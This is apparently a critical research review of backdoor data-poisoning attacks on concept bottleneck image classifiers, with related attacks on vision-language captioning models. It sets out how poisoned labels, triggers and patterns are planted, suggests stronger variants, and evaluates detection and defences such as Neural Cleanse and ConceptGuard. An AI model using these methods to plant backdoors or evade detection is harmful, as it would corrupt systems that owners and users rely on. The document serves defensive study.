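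| Model | Change to the photograph | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | None | Ordinary birds that the enlarged target class attracts |
| Poisoned | U-Net trained to produce the trigger | The published attack |
| False class labels only | U-Net trained to produce the trigger | Success without planted concepts |
| Clean | U-Net trained to produce the trigger | Success without any poisoning |
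| Clean | U-Net trained to produce the target class | A direct attack that needs no backdoor |

Each model needs its own U-Net because the three concept predictors will differ. The image changes have to be equally large in every test, or a higher success rate could come from altering the photographs more. For each model, the researchers should report how often g outputs the full trigger.

Poisoning would account for most of the 53.29% success rate if the trigger succeeded on 5% of birds with the clean model, but for almost none of it if the trigger succeeded on 50%. If the direct attack beats the published attack with equally small changes, an attacker who already has the weights would not succeed more often by poisoning the data.

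A difference of a few points between single runs would not be conclusive, since the group's concept-space results differ by up to 9 points between experiments. The comparison needs several training runs and more than one target species. The researchers could also connect the clean model's g to the poisoned model's f, and the poisoned model's g to the clean model's f, to see whether poisoning makes the trigger easier to produce or makes f respond to it more strongly. Finally, they should train a U-Net on a separate copy of the poisoned model and apply it to the victim, because only this version of the attack is available to someone who has just the training data.

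## Which other kinds of poisoning could reach these classifiers?

CAT and CAT+ write false labels into random records, so the concept predictor g can't learn from the photographs which birds should get the trigger. Other poisoning designs tie the false labels to image features that a network can detect, or add a pattern to the photographs. These designs could be more dangerous to a CBM, provided the pattern's effect passes through the concept layer. Researchers have tested them on ordinary image classifiers and vision-language models, but apparently never on a CBM, so their effect on one has to be inferred from how they work.

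### Changing only the class labels

An ordinary image backdoor relies on a pattern in the training images, but Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, showed that changing the class labels can be enough. Their method, FLIP, works out which labels to change in three steps:

1. The attacker privately trains a model on images that do carry the pattern, and saves its weights at many points during training.
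2. From saved weights $\theta_k$, the attacker takes one training step on a batch that includes patterned images, which gives $\theta_{k+1}$. A second step from the same point uses clean versions of those images with adjustable labels, which gives $\phi_{k+1}$. The attacker then adjusts the labels to bring the two results together.
3. The adjusted labels are mixtures of classes. The attacker picks the images whose mixtures most strongly favour a wrong class, and gives them that class as their label.

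The second step minimises

$$L=\frac{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\rVert^2}{\lVert\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\rVert^2}$$

When the victim model trains on clean images with the altered labels, its weights follow roughly the same training trajectory as a backdoored model's. The model then responds to a pattern that was not in its training images, and the attacker only has to add that pattern to a test image.

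The main tests used CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes of animals and vehicles. The attacker tried to have trucks classified as something else, with these success rates:

| Labels changed | Faint ripples over the image | Patches in the four corners | Three altered pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 (0.3%) | 12.4% | 28.4% | 3.3% |
| 300 (0.6%) | 54.9% | 95.3% | 6.0% |
| 500 (1%) | 87.2% | 99.6% | 10.8% |
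| 1,000 (2%) | 99.4% | 99.5% | 21.2% |

With the ripples and 1,000 changed labels, clean accuracy fell from 92.38% to 90.68%.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) report weaker results for FLIP in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*. Averaged over six datasets, FLIP often lowered clean accuracy by more than 8 points by the time it passed 50% success. They attacked images from every class except the target, which is harder than attacking trucks alone. They also object that the attacker has to know the victim's architecture. Jha and colleagues got 98% success when they designed 1,500 label changes for one small network and used them on a similar one, but only 40% when the victim retrained just the last layer of a large pretrained network. The concept predictor in a CBM is usually a large pretrained network too.

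A CBM is also harder to attack with FLIP. Under independent and sequential training, g learns only from the concept labels, which are still correct, so nothing trains it to predict albatross concepts from ripples. Joint training lets the class loss reach g, but with the settings Lai and colleagues used, the concept loss probably outweighs it. As published, FLIP therefore looks like a weak threat to a CBM. An attacker with access to the concept labels could run the same procedure on those instead, and would have over a hundred labels to adjust for each photograph.

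### Triggers that photographs already contain

A class-label attack is more likely to succeed if the trigger is a concept that g already predicts. *C² ATTACK* (Hu, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack of this kind on CLIP, called Concept Confusion. The attacker scores every training image for a chosen concept and gives the top 1% the target class label. An unaltered photograph that shows the concept strongly enough can later set off the backdoor.

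The attacked model was CLIP's image encoder, fine-tuned together with a new classification layer. In the main results for ten concepts on each dataset, the attack succeeded on 100% of CIFAR-10 images that showed the concept strongly, 93.5–96.4% for CIFAR-100 and 90.0–93.6% for Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.1% to 96.4–97.8%. The threat model gives the attacker full control of training, though relabelling requires only the images, their labels and a tool for scoring concepts.

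Some of the CIFAR-10 results are less striking than they look. In several tests, "airplane" is both the trigger concept and the target class. A tenth of the training images are airplanes, so the 1% of images that score highest for that concept should be almost all airplanes, and relabelling them as airplanes changes nothing. Hu and colleagues don't mention excluding images already in the target class, and their selection formula includes them. Another of the ten triggers is "oven", but CIFAR-10 has no class of ovens or anything similar. That backdoor probably responds to whatever the scoring tool misidentifies as an oven, and a photograph of a real oven might not activate it.

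Two of the three scoring tools in the experiments were variants of the CBM, but only the attacker used CBMs.

If the victim were a CBM, the attack would depend heavily on whether the trigger is in its list of concepts. A trigger such as "water in the background" has no unit in a layer of bird attributes, so f would receive it only through leakage. If the trigger is on the list, the attack avoids the main weakness of CAT. The concept predictor learns nothing false, because the concept really is in the photograph, and f learns from the altered class labels to predict "albatross" when that concept is present. This could work under all three training regimes.

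The attacker still has to find a trigger common enough for f to learn but rare enough to cause few visible mistakes. Even the rarest attributes in the bird data each occur in roughly 240 training photographs, but two of them would occur together in only about ten if they were independent. The attacker could relabel all ten, but f might not learn much from so few, given how poorly two-concept triggers did in the CAT experiments.

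Xu and colleagues use a generator to find a natural feature that can serve as the trigger. The generator learns to draw two versions of an image of any given class, and a second network learns to tell them apart. That network then scores the real training images, and the attacker relabels the top 0.5% of those outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 97.9% of the time and reduced clean accuracy by less than a percentage point. At test time, the generator redraws the attacker's image in the trigger version, so the input is no longer an untouched photograph. The method also favours features that vary within a class and don't help to identify it, such as background colour. A bird CBM is least likely to include such features in its concept list.

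Similar triggers work on models that write text about images. *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models* (Shen, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) describes Concept-Thresholding Poisoning, which inserts a fixed phrase into the training captions of images that strongly show a concept such as "dog". The captioning model LLaVA then produced the phrase for 95.8–100% of such images across three datasets. On COCO, the largest of the three, the attack lowered a standard measure of caption quality from 137.8 to 118.0, a bigger drop than four of the five rival attacks caused. The attacker also gives the poisoned examples extra weight in the training loss, which someone who can only edit data cannot do. *Backdooring VLMs via Concept-Driven Triggers*, a workshop paper on the same kind of attack, reports that the success rate correlates with how strongly the image shows the concept.

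### Changing only the concept labels

The concept predictor is a multi-label model, since it gives each photograph many yes-or-no labels. In *Clean-Image Backdoor*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) attacked ordinary multi-label models by falsifying only their training labels. Their trigger is a combination of objects in an image, such as a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light. The attacker changes the labels of training images that contain all of these objects, so that the model later misses an object, reports one that isn't there or confuses one with another.

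Xu and colleagues tested this attack on VOC07, a collection of everyday photographs. It succeeded 87.5% of the time, and their own method succeeded 67.5% of the time. But this attack did more damage to recognition of the attacked class, whose average precision was 74.8%, compared with 93.5% under their method. Both results show that a multi-label network can learn false labels from unaltered pictures if the attacker selects them by content.

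This suggests an attack on CBMs that needs no access to the class labels. The attacker picks birds that share a rare and visible combination, say a red crown and a forked tail, and replaces their concept labels with those of an albatross, leaving the class labels correct. If g learns the association, it will predict albatross concepts for any new bird with that combination, and f will classify the bird as an albatross even though f has learned nothing false. With independent training, f's training data would include some contradictory records, but the attack could still work. If the attacker altered 60 records spread evenly over ten species, the albatross concept labels would be attached to about 30 real albatrosses and at most six birds of any other species.

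A crowd worker who labels attributes could carry out this attack if given enough photographs, whereas CAT also requires access to the class labels. However, the attacker cannot add the trigger to an image and has to find one that already contains it, which is the same drawback that *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) points out in the original attack.

### Changing the photographs

The older line of work leaves all labels correct and alters the images. In feature collision, from Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, the attacker chooses one test photograph t, say of a gull, and a photograph b from the class it should end up in. Writing φ for the network's internal features, the attacker looks for a training image p that resembles b to a person and t to the network:

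$$p=\arg\min_x\;\lVert\phi(x)-\phi(t)\rVert^2+\beta\,\lVert x-b\rVert^2$$

An honest annotator labels image p as an albatross. Training on this label moves the classifier's boundary, so the gull, whose features are nearly the same as p's, ends up on the albatross side.

Shafahi and colleagues froze a network's features, trained only its last layer, and got each of 1,099 test photographs of dogs and fish misclassified using its own poisoned image. They attribute this success partly to the layer having more trainable weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), which let it fit every image. When all layers were trainable, attacks using about 50 poisoned images succeeded up to 60% of the time. MetaPoison (2020) extended the approach to networks trained from scratch by simulating a few steps of the victim's training while designing the images.

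Some CBMs freeze their image features and train only a concept layer on top. Such a layer would typically have 2,048 weights for each concept, fewer than the 5,994 photographs in the standard bird training set, so it could not simply fit every photograph. The attacker would also control only one photograph, which would have to shift many concepts at once.

Later clean-label attacks do plant a trigger. *Narcissus* reports misclassifying arbitrary inputs after altering less than 0.05% of the training set, using only images from the target class and public data. *Checkerboard* (2026) derives its pattern from a formula, with no training data or practice model. The *Narcissus* figure doesn't carry over to the bird dataset, where 0.05% is three photographs, but the method might. If the attacker adds the pattern to albatross photographs and leaves every label correct, g could learn to predict albatross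 concepts from the pattern. The attacker would then add the same pattern to any gull photograph at test time, which is much easier than training a U-Net against the victim's weights, as Lai and colleagues did. The attack may fail because g can already recognise an albatross from the bird itself, so learning the pattern would do little to reduce its training error.

The closest experiment to a CBM comes from Corallo, Conti and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* Their model also predicts concepts from an image, but fixed logical rules take the place of f, and training uses no concept labels. In a driving task, a network predicted 21 yes-or-no concepts about the scene and the rules turned them into actions. The attacker put a small patch on 10% of the training images and changed their action labels. These are the average success rates over five runs:

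| Target action | Ordinary network | Concepts and rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| Stop | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| No action | 99.6% | 99.3% |
| Forward and stop together | 99.7% | 0% |

The concept layer offered almost no protection unless the rules forbade the target. Corallo and colleagues call a target reachable if some set of concepts produces it. In a CBM, any class that f ever predicts is reachable, so a CBM would lack this protection.

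A CBM's concept labels might help it resist a patch attack. On a gull with a patch, correct concept labels train the concept predictor g to ignore the patch, while the false class label trains it to respond. The attacker could remove this conflict by falsifying the concept labels too, which Corallo and colleagues leave to future work. Each altered record would then contain a gull with a patch, a full set of albatross concepts and the albatross class label. g could learn to predict those concepts from the patch, and f would receive only ordinary albatross descriptions. This looks like the most dangerous combination for a CBM, since it should work under any training regime and the attacker could trigger it with an image alone. It also requires the most access, because the attacker has to supply photographs as well as both kinds of label.

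### A bottleneck that only the attacker uses

The second attack from Shen and colleagues uses a concept bottleneck to poison a captioning model that doesn't have one. The attack aims to stop the model from writing a word such as "cat", although no training caption contains that word. The attacker attaches a concept layer to the model and finds the 20 or so concepts that contribute most to the word. Further training pushes those concepts towards zero and keeps the model's normal output close to the concept layer's output. The attacker then removes the layer and releases the model with its original architecture.

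The word "cat" disappeared from 34.1% of the relevant captions on Flickr8K, 70.5% on Flickr30K and 98.9% on COCO. When captions were produced through the concept layer, the Flickr8K figure rose to 98.9%, so a model that kept its bottleneck might be more exposed. However, the caption attack succeeds whenever "cat" is missing, whatever replaces it, while CAT has to produce one chosen class. The caption attack also requires rewriting the training objective, so someone who can only alter records could not carry it out.

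### Tampering with the examples that define a concept

Some CBMs have no table of concept labels to attack. A post-hoc CBM adds a concept layer to a trained network and can learn each concept from a small set of hand-picked images, as *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* describes. For example, a linear classifier separates the network's features for images of striped things from its features for random images, and the direction that separates them serves as the "striped" concept.

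Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, attacked such directions before anyone had published an attack on CBM concept labels. They change each example image x by a small δ that moves its features towards μ, the average features of unrelated images or of another concept:

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\mu\rVert$$

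The attack could change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255 (the limit ε), and a typical concept had 40 examples. After the attack, a standard explanation tool no longer showed stripes as important for recognising zebras. In the targeted version, the tool showed corgis as important for recognising honeycombs. Changes designed on one network also distorted the tool's results on two others, including a Vision Transformer.

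These experiments changed the explanation of the classifier but not the classifier itself. A post-hoc CBM would be affected more deeply, because its class predictor takes the concept scores as input. But the developer trains that predictor after fixing the concept directions, using correct class labels, so it would adapt to whatever the "striped" score now measures. Accuracy might barely fall, but a person who corrected the "striped" score by hand would be changing something other than stripes. An attacker who wanted to steer inputs to a chosen class would need a direction that responds to a pattern they can add to an image, and Brown and Kvinge did not try to build one. Still, 40 images are far fewer than the thousands of records behind a concept in the bird dataset.

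### When a model writes the concept labels

An attacker might try to corrupt a vision-language model that supplies the labels. A conventional backdoor in the model would probably achieve little, because the model would still describe clean training photographs correctly. Jha and colleagues found this in a related setting, where one network (the student) learns from the predictions of another (the teacher). The teacher responded to its trigger 99.9% of the time, but a student trained on its labels for clean images did so only 0.2% of the time. The backdoor did pass to the student when they used a version of FLIP to choose the teacher's labels for those images. A malicious labelling service could choose concept scores in the same way.

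An attacker could also tamper with the reference images that show the labeller what a concept looks like. In the contamination test from *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, false positives rose by only 3.4 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.157). For each of 293 bird concepts, the researchers chose a second, conflicting concept at random and checked only one image of it, about 293 images in all. With so few images, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect, as a rough 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of about 8.

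Reference images may have little influence on this labeller. Providing them raised its agreement with the human labels only from 65.9% to 69.5%, which limits what an attacker could gain by corrupting a fifth of them.

A deliberate attacker, though, would choose a second concept that resembles the first rather than pick one at random. To get the label "red belly" on birds that don't have one, they would use images of rufous bellies, which human annotators already confuse with red ones, and they might replace far more than five images. They could also alter the pixels of the reference images, as Brown and Kvinge did, or rewrite the concept's description. The experiment tests none of these attacks. It also doesn't train a CBM on the resulting labels, so it doesn't show whether one would learn a backdoor.

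## Would anyone notice the altered records?

Someone who read the concept labels one record at a time would probably miss the altered ones, and Lai and colleagues tested no other way of inspecting the records. But a dirty-label attack leaves clearer evidence elsewhere in the training data. In their bird experiments, even the lowest injection rate made the target class about three times as large as any other species, and most of its photographs showed the wrong bird. Someone who has only the trained model has less evidence. Neural Cleanse, the only detection tool the group tried, did not find the target class.

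### Reading the concept labels by eye

Lai and colleagues mixed 30 altered bird records with 30 clean ones and asked three computer vision experts to pick out the altered ones. They also put the task to GPT-4V, a 2023 OpenAI model that reads both images and text, three times. They report each evaluator's accuracy, precision, recall and F1 score, and the numbers of flagged records follow from those figures:

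| Evaluator | Altered records flagged (of 30) | Clean records flagged (of 30) | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 30 | 29 | 51.7% | 0.674 |
| Expert 2 | 8 | 9 | 48.3% | 0.340 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 2 | 48.3% | 0.061 |
| GPT-4V, run 1 | 26 | 30 | 43.3% | 0.605 |
| GPT-4V, run 2 | 28 | 30 | 46.7% | 0.636 |
| GPT-4V, run 3 | 29 | 30 | 48.3% | 0.652 |

All six accuracies are consistent with guessing. Someone who tossed a coin for each of the 60 records would score between 37% and 63% in about 19 tests out of 20.

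The F1 scores, which Lai and colleagues quote in their main text, make some evaluators look better than this. F1 combines precision P, the share of flagged records that really are altered, with recall R, the share of altered records that the evaluator flags:

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Someone who flags all 60 records without reading them has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.667. Five of the six evaluators scored lower than that. Expert 1 scored slightly higher by flagging 59 records and clearing one that was clean. GPT-4V flagged every clean record in every run, and all seven records it cleared were altered. Only Expert 2 flagged many records and cleared many others, but flagged about as many clean records as altered ones.

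The GPT-4V result is weak evidence about how well a language model could detect poisoned records. The prompt contained an image, its concept values, and instructions to answer 1 if the record was poisoned and 0 if not. It didn't explain what poisoning meant or include a clean record for comparison. GPT-4V is also far behind current models.

The experts received each record with its photograph and class label, but were told to avoid relying on either. If the test records were the same as those in the training set, an altered one might show a gull with the label "albatross". An expert free to use both the photograph and the label could have caught many such records without reading the concepts.

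The experts also don't seem to have tallied the labels. Lai and colleagues don't say how large the trigger was in this test or which of the two attacks they used. If they used CAT with 20 concepts, all 30 altered records had a 1 in the same 20 places. Counting how often each concept occurred in the 60 records would then have shown 20 concepts that were each present in at least half of them, and all present together in the same 30. In the interviews afterwards, none of the experts had noticed a consistent pattern, though a short program would probably have found one.

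### Counting the records in each class

A dirty-label attack enlarges the target class. If a dataset has K classes of equal size and the attacker alters a share p of all records, the target class becomes about 1 + pK times as large as before. The table applies this to the bird and AwA training sets:

| Dataset and injection rate | Records added to target class | Target class afterwards | Average other class afterwards |
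|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 1% | 60 | 90 | 30 |
| Birds, 2% | 120 | 150 | 29 |
| Birds, 5% | 300 | 330 | 28 |
| Birds, 10% | 599 | 629 | 27 |
| AwA, 2% | 373 | 746 | 365 |
| AwA, 5% | 933 | 1,306 | 354 |
| AwA, 10% | 1,865 | 2,238 | 335 |

On birds, the larger class would be hard to miss, because a species with 150 photographs would be at the top of any list sorted by size. The AwA figures assume a target class of average size. AwA's classes already differ in size, so an owner might not question one that had doubled, though a class of more than 2,000 images should look suspicious.

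This is only a calculation, and no published test of CAT or CAT+ includes such a check. Lai and colleagues don't report class sizes after poisoning, and neither does *Guarding the Gate*, whose defence trains on the poisoned data. The attack paper's abstract describes CAT+ as "statistically indistinguishable from natural data", but the paper contains no statistical test of the training records.

Counting the records in each class works less well when there are few classes. The knee x-ray task has four grades of arthritis, so a 2% injection rate would enlarge an average class by only 8%, too little to look odd. An attacker could also choose a target class that is already large or alter fewer records, but in the bird task even a 0.5% rate would double the target class. A clean-label attack wouldn't change the class sizes at all.

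Listing the distinct concept vectors in each class could also expose the altered AwA records. All photographs of the same animal have the same 85 concept labels, so a clean class contains exactly one distinct vector. After a dirty-label attack, the target class would contain its own vector and a different one for each animal whose records the attacker used, up to 50 in all, so the check would work at any injection rate. It would also expose a clean-label attack, unless the attacker had altered the whole class. The same check would work on bird data if the attacker edited the records after a majority vote, but not on the data of Lai and colleagues, who skipped the vote.

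### Checking the photographs

An owner could notice the altered records without counting anything, by looking at some of the pictures. At a 1% injection rate, 60 of the 90 photographs in the target class show some other species, so someone who opened three at random would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one wrong bird. The share of photographs showing another species rises to 80% at a 2% rate and 95% at 10%.

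The chance of noticing depends heavily on how the owner picks photographs to check. In a random sample from the whole training set, only one record in a hundred would be altered, so the owner would need to check about 300 to have a 95% chance of including even one. A single wrong label among 300 would look like an ordinary mistake. The owner could instead check three photographs from each of the 200 species, or 600 in all, which one person could do in a few hours.

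Since the attacker picks records at random, most of the mislabeled birds should look nothing like the target species. A more careful attacker could use only species that resemble the target, and then perhaps only a bird expert would notice. The class sizes would still be just as lopsided, and the attack might be weaker because the model would learn the trigger only on similar birds. In medicine, the reviewer would have to be a radiologist.

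### How much can ordinary errors hide?

Lai and colleagues argue that honest mistakes in the concept labels help the attacker, because an auditor can't easily tell an annotator's error from a planted one. Their test partly supports this. One expert described focusing on how the concepts related to the images, despite the instructions, and complained that much of the data was mislabelled. If this was the expert who flagged 59 of the 60 records, as the numbering suggests, then comparing concepts with photographs made almost every record look suspicious, including 29 clean ones.

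Across the whole dataset, the attack adds little error. With a 20-concept trigger and a 10% injection rate, it rewrites at most

$$0.10\times\frac{20}{116}\approx 1.7\%$$

of the concept labels, and fewer in practice, because some already have the trigger's value. At a 1% rate, the limit is 0.17%.

The attack changes at most about a sixth as many concept labels as the mildest random noise that Park and colleagues tested. Under independent training, flipping 10% of the labels lowered the bird model's accuracy by 16.6 points, and flipping 40% left it only 4.0% accurate. Under joint training, which the attack experiments used, the model was still 75.2% accurate at 10% noise and 50.1% accurate at 40%. An owner who watched only accuracy would therefore have little reason to suspect the altered labels, especially at low injection rates, where clean accuracy hardly falls.

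Park and colleagues found that random label errors reduced accuracy more than average for about 23% of concepts, which they call susceptible. With 20% of labels wrong, the model predicted susceptible concepts correctly 66.5% of the time and the others 99.0% of the time. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the prediction were all susceptible. An owner with limited time would sensibly recheck those labels first, but might then reach the trigger last, because CAT picks concepts that matter little to the target class.

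The planted errors are much more noticeable within a single record. If honest mistakes affect 10% of labels independently, a typical bird record has about 12 wrong labels out of 116, and very few records have more than 20. Adding a 20-concept trigger could raise the number to almost 30, so a second annotator relabelling the record would disagree with it far more than usual. Real mistakes are less evenly spread, though. A careless worker can get many labels wrong on the same photograph, which can make altered records harder to spot.

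Every altered record also has the same 20 values, and random mistakes rarely repeat like this. The repetition changes how often each concept occurs. A concept present in 250 training photographs before a 10% attack could be present in more than 800 afterwards, with nearly all of the increase in one class. Park and colleagues came closest to this when they corrupted concept labels only in records whose class label was also wrong, but they chose the wrong classes at random, so their noise had neither an oversized class nor a repeated pattern.

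Labels written by a language model could make an attacker's changes harder to notice. When Park and colleagues had ChatGPT label the bird concepts for each species, its labels agreed with the human ones only 21.8% of the time. That figure can't cover all the labels, because most are 0 and answering "absent" every time would score far higher, but it may count only the concepts marked as present. A model trained on ChatGPT's labels was still 68.5% accurate, 5.8 points below one trained on the human labels. Anyone who checked such a dataset against the photographs would probably find errors in most records, even if no one had tampered with it.

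### What Neural Cleanse searched for

An owner who has only the trained model can't inspect the records, but can check whether the model's mistakes favour a particular class. Wang, Yao and colleagues found in *Neural Cleanse* that this check consistently failed on one of their backdoored models, a traffic sign classifier.

Their own method tries to reconstruct the trigger. It assumes that a backdoor is a shortcut, so that a much smaller change to the image is enough to reach the target class than to reach any other. For each class t, the method searches for a pattern Δ and a mask m that, applied to any image x, make the model predict t:

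$$x'=(1-m)\odot x+m\odot\Delta$$

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;L_Y\big(f(g(x')),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image there (⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel). The second term adds up the mask values, so the search prefers small masks. The method adjusts λ as it goes, so that the pattern works on more than 99% of the images. Once it has a mask size s for every class, it computes an anomaly index:

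$$\text{index}=\frac{|s-\text{median}|}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the mask sizes from their median. An index above 2 marks a class as unusual, but only an unusually small mask counts as a sign of a backdoor. In the original experiments, all six backdoored models had an index above 3, and their unpoisoned versions stayed below 2.

Lai and colleagues ran the method on a bird model poisoned by CAT, with a 20-concept trigger, a 10% injection rate and class 0 as the target. They did not test CAT+. They list 15 of the 200 classes, and the figures imply a median mask size of about 25,051:

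| Class | Mask size | Difference from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (true target) | 25,233 | +181 | 1.04 |
| 2 | 25,490 | +439 | 2.51 |
| 16 | 24,659 | −392 | 2.24 |
| 44 | 24,596 | −455 | 2.60 |

The true target has an index of 1.04, well below the threshold of 2. Its mask is also larger than the median, so lowering the threshold would not have helped. The method flagged classes 16 and 44 instead. If mask sizes follow a normal distribution, chance alone would put about four or five of the 200 classes far enough below the median to be flagged. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that this threshold sometimes produces very high false positive rates on ordinary image models too.

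The mask sizes raise doubts about whether the search worked. If the mask covers a 256 × 256 image, as the other settings suggest, a size of 25,051 is about 38% of the picture. When Wang and colleagues reconstructed a trigger for a face recognition model with slightly smaller images, the mask size was 171, or 0.3% of the picture. In the bird test, all 15 listed masks are within 2% of the median, so the search found little difference between the classes. It may have stopped too early or put too little weight on keeping the masks small. Lai and colleagues could have checked whether Neural Cleanse would find an ordinary pixel patch planted in the same kind of CBM, but they report no such test.

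Even a search that worked properly might have missed CAT, because it would have had to find a single patch that makes g output all 20 trigger concepts on almost every bird. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues, describes a similar problem in ordinary networks, where methods that look for a fixed pattern in the input fail when the trigger lies in the model's internal features, as with a change of image style.

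Lai and colleagues offer another explanation, that rare combinations of attributes occur often enough in nature for poisoned records to pass as unusual but valid birds. This doesn't explain why Neural Cleanse failed, because it never examines the training records. It also fits poorly with the attack, which depends on a combination that rarely appears in clean records.

A fairer test would run the same search on the concepts. The owner would feed clean photographs through g and then look for the smallest set of concepts that, when overwritten, sends nearly all of the birds to class t:

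$$\min_{m,v}\sum_i L_Y\big(f((1-m)\odot g(x^{(i)})+m\odot v),\,t\big)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

Here m has one value for each concept and v holds the values to write in. The search would involve 116 concepts instead of more than 65,000 pixels, and f is a small network, so it should be quick even for 200 classes. No one appears to have published results for such a search on a CBM.

The search might not succeed either. A 20-concept trigger takes up 17% of the concept vector, and large triggers are harder to detect because their masks are no longer unusually small. In tests by Wang, Yao and colleagues, detection failed once the trigger covered more than about 19% of a traffic sign or 18% of a handwritten digit. On a model that distinguished 1,283 faces, the method could still find triggers covering up to 39% of the image. They attribute the difference to the larger number of classes, which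 would favour a search on 200 bird species. *Pick your Poison* (2023) warns that an attacker who knows the detection threshold can design a trigger large enough to escape detection, even if the defender reconstructs it correctly.

Clean classes could cause false alarms as well. *Pick your Poison* describes a case in which Neural Cleanse reconstructed a "trigger" for the class "airplane" that looked like an actual airplane. A search on concepts could similarly return a plain description of an albatross, since writing that description into any bird's concept vector should make an unpoisoned model predict "albatross".

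An owner could at least read the result, because it would be a list of named concepts. A trigger from CAT should look out of place because its concepts have little to do with the target species. One reading of CAT+'s search implies that it selects the target's most distinctive features. If so, its trigger would look much like a clean model's description of the species.

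## How well do the proposed defences work?

ConceptGuard, a defence from the group that developed CAT, lowers the success rate of CAT and CAT+ in almost every published test. On birds, the average reduction is between a third and two thirds. ConceptGuard also has a mathematical guarantee, but with the group's settings for birds it covers triggers of at most two concepts, and its proof fails when the attacker changes class labels. Neural Cleanse, which missed the target class, appears to be the only other defence tested on these attacks. Several existing methods might help, and a short calculation shows where some of them would stop working.

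### Dividing the concepts between classifiers

*Guarding the Gate* builds the defence in four steps:

1. Convert the name of each concept into a text embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for names with similar meanings. For birds, the group first rewrote "has_bill_shape::dagger" as "Bill shape is dagger". For AwA, GPT-4 turned each one-word concept into a sentence.
2. Sort the concepts into m groups with k-means, a standard clustering algorithm.
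3. Train a separate CBM for each group. Every model trains on all the photographs and class labels, but only on its own group's concept labels.
4. Let the m models vote on each new input. If two classes tie, the one with the lower number wins.

With four groups, each model receives about five of the concepts in a 20-concept trigger, and small triggers usually work less well. But each model has about 29 concepts instead of 116, so the trigger still takes up the same share of its input. The grouping would help more if the trigger fell into one or two groups, because the other models could then outvote the models for those groups. That is unlikely here, since CAT and CAT+ choose concepts by their statistics, not their meaning. If 20 concepts fall at random into four equal groups, the chance that at least one group gets none is only about 1%.

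An attacker who knows the list of concepts could run the same clustering and spread the trigger evenly across the groups. The researchers did not test this.

ConceptGuard can also make honest users' corrections less effective. Someone who corrects a bird's wing colour by hand changes at most one vote out of four, so the correction may have no effect on the prediction. *Guarding the Gate* states that ConceptGuard preserves interpretability but reports no test of such corrections.

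### How far do the success rates fall?

The main experiment altered 5% of the records, with 20 trigger concepts for birds and 17 for AwA. The accuracy columns refer to inputs without the trigger:

| Dataset and attack | Success rate, no defence | Success rate, ConceptGuard | Accuracy, no defence | Accuracy, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (m = 4), CAT | 44.66% | 11.55% | 78.01% | 78.75% |
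| Birds (m = 4), CAT+ | 89.68% | 17.16% | 78.66% | 78.56% |
| AwA (m = 6), CAT | 48.24% | 13.68% | 87.86% | 91.20% |
| AwA (m = 6), CAT+ | 63.81% | 9.24% | 88.32% | 91.21% |

These are large reductions, but the experiment doesn't show that dividing the concepts caused them. ConceptGuard takes a vote among several networks, while the unprotected model uses one, and voting often improves results by itself. On unpoisoned bird data, the four models were between 77.6% and 81.3% accurate individually and 83.03% together. A fairer comparison would include four CBMs that each use all 116 concepts, and four that each use a random quarter of them. The paper reports neither. It also doesn't report accuracy for inputs with the trigger, so a gull that is no longer classified as an albatross may still be assigned to another wrong species.

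The bird result for CAT+ is also unusually good. With the same 5% of records altered, the defended success rate was between 34% and 42% for triggers of 12, 15, 17 and 23 concepts. Averaging over all five trigger sizes, with four groups, gives:

| Records altered | CAT, no defence | CAT, ConceptGuard | CAT+, no defence | CAT+, ConceptGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20.3% | 13.0% | 56.0% | 20.5% |
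| 5% | 34.2% | 15.2% | 67.8% | 34.3% |
| 10% | 49.1% | 33.0% | 73.3% | 38.9% |

ConceptGuard lowered the attack's success rate in 28 of these 30 comparisons. In the other two, both for CAT with 23 concepts, the rate rose slightly, from 20.42% to 23.28% at a 2% injection rate and from 47.02% to 48.20% at 10%.

The tie-breaking rule may have made the defence look worse than it is. The target in these runs was probably class 0, which wins every tie because it has the lowest number. If the four models predict four different species and one of them is class 0, that single vote is enough for the attack to succeed. The same attack targeting the last species in the list would lose every tie. Adding up the models' probabilities instead of counting votes would avoid most ties.

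### The number of groups

The group concludes that more groups generally lower the success rate. The results are less orderly than that, as these success rates show:

| Groups | Birds 5%, CAT | Birds 5%, CAT+ | Birds 10%, CAT | Birds 10%, CAT+ | AwA 5%, CAT | AwA 5%, CAT+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 44.66% | 89.68% | 60.48% | 92.40% | 48.24% | 63.81% |
| 3 | 30.78% | 42.75% | 41.67% | 57.46% | 28.84% | 57.56% |
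| 4 | 11.55% | 17.16% | 38.50% | 34.21% | 48.77% | 5.36% |
| 5 | 25.95% | 16.64% | 29.55% | 28.24% | 10.54% | 67.54% |
| 6 | 23.84% | 20.12% | 29.55% | 28.78% | 13.68% | 9.24% |
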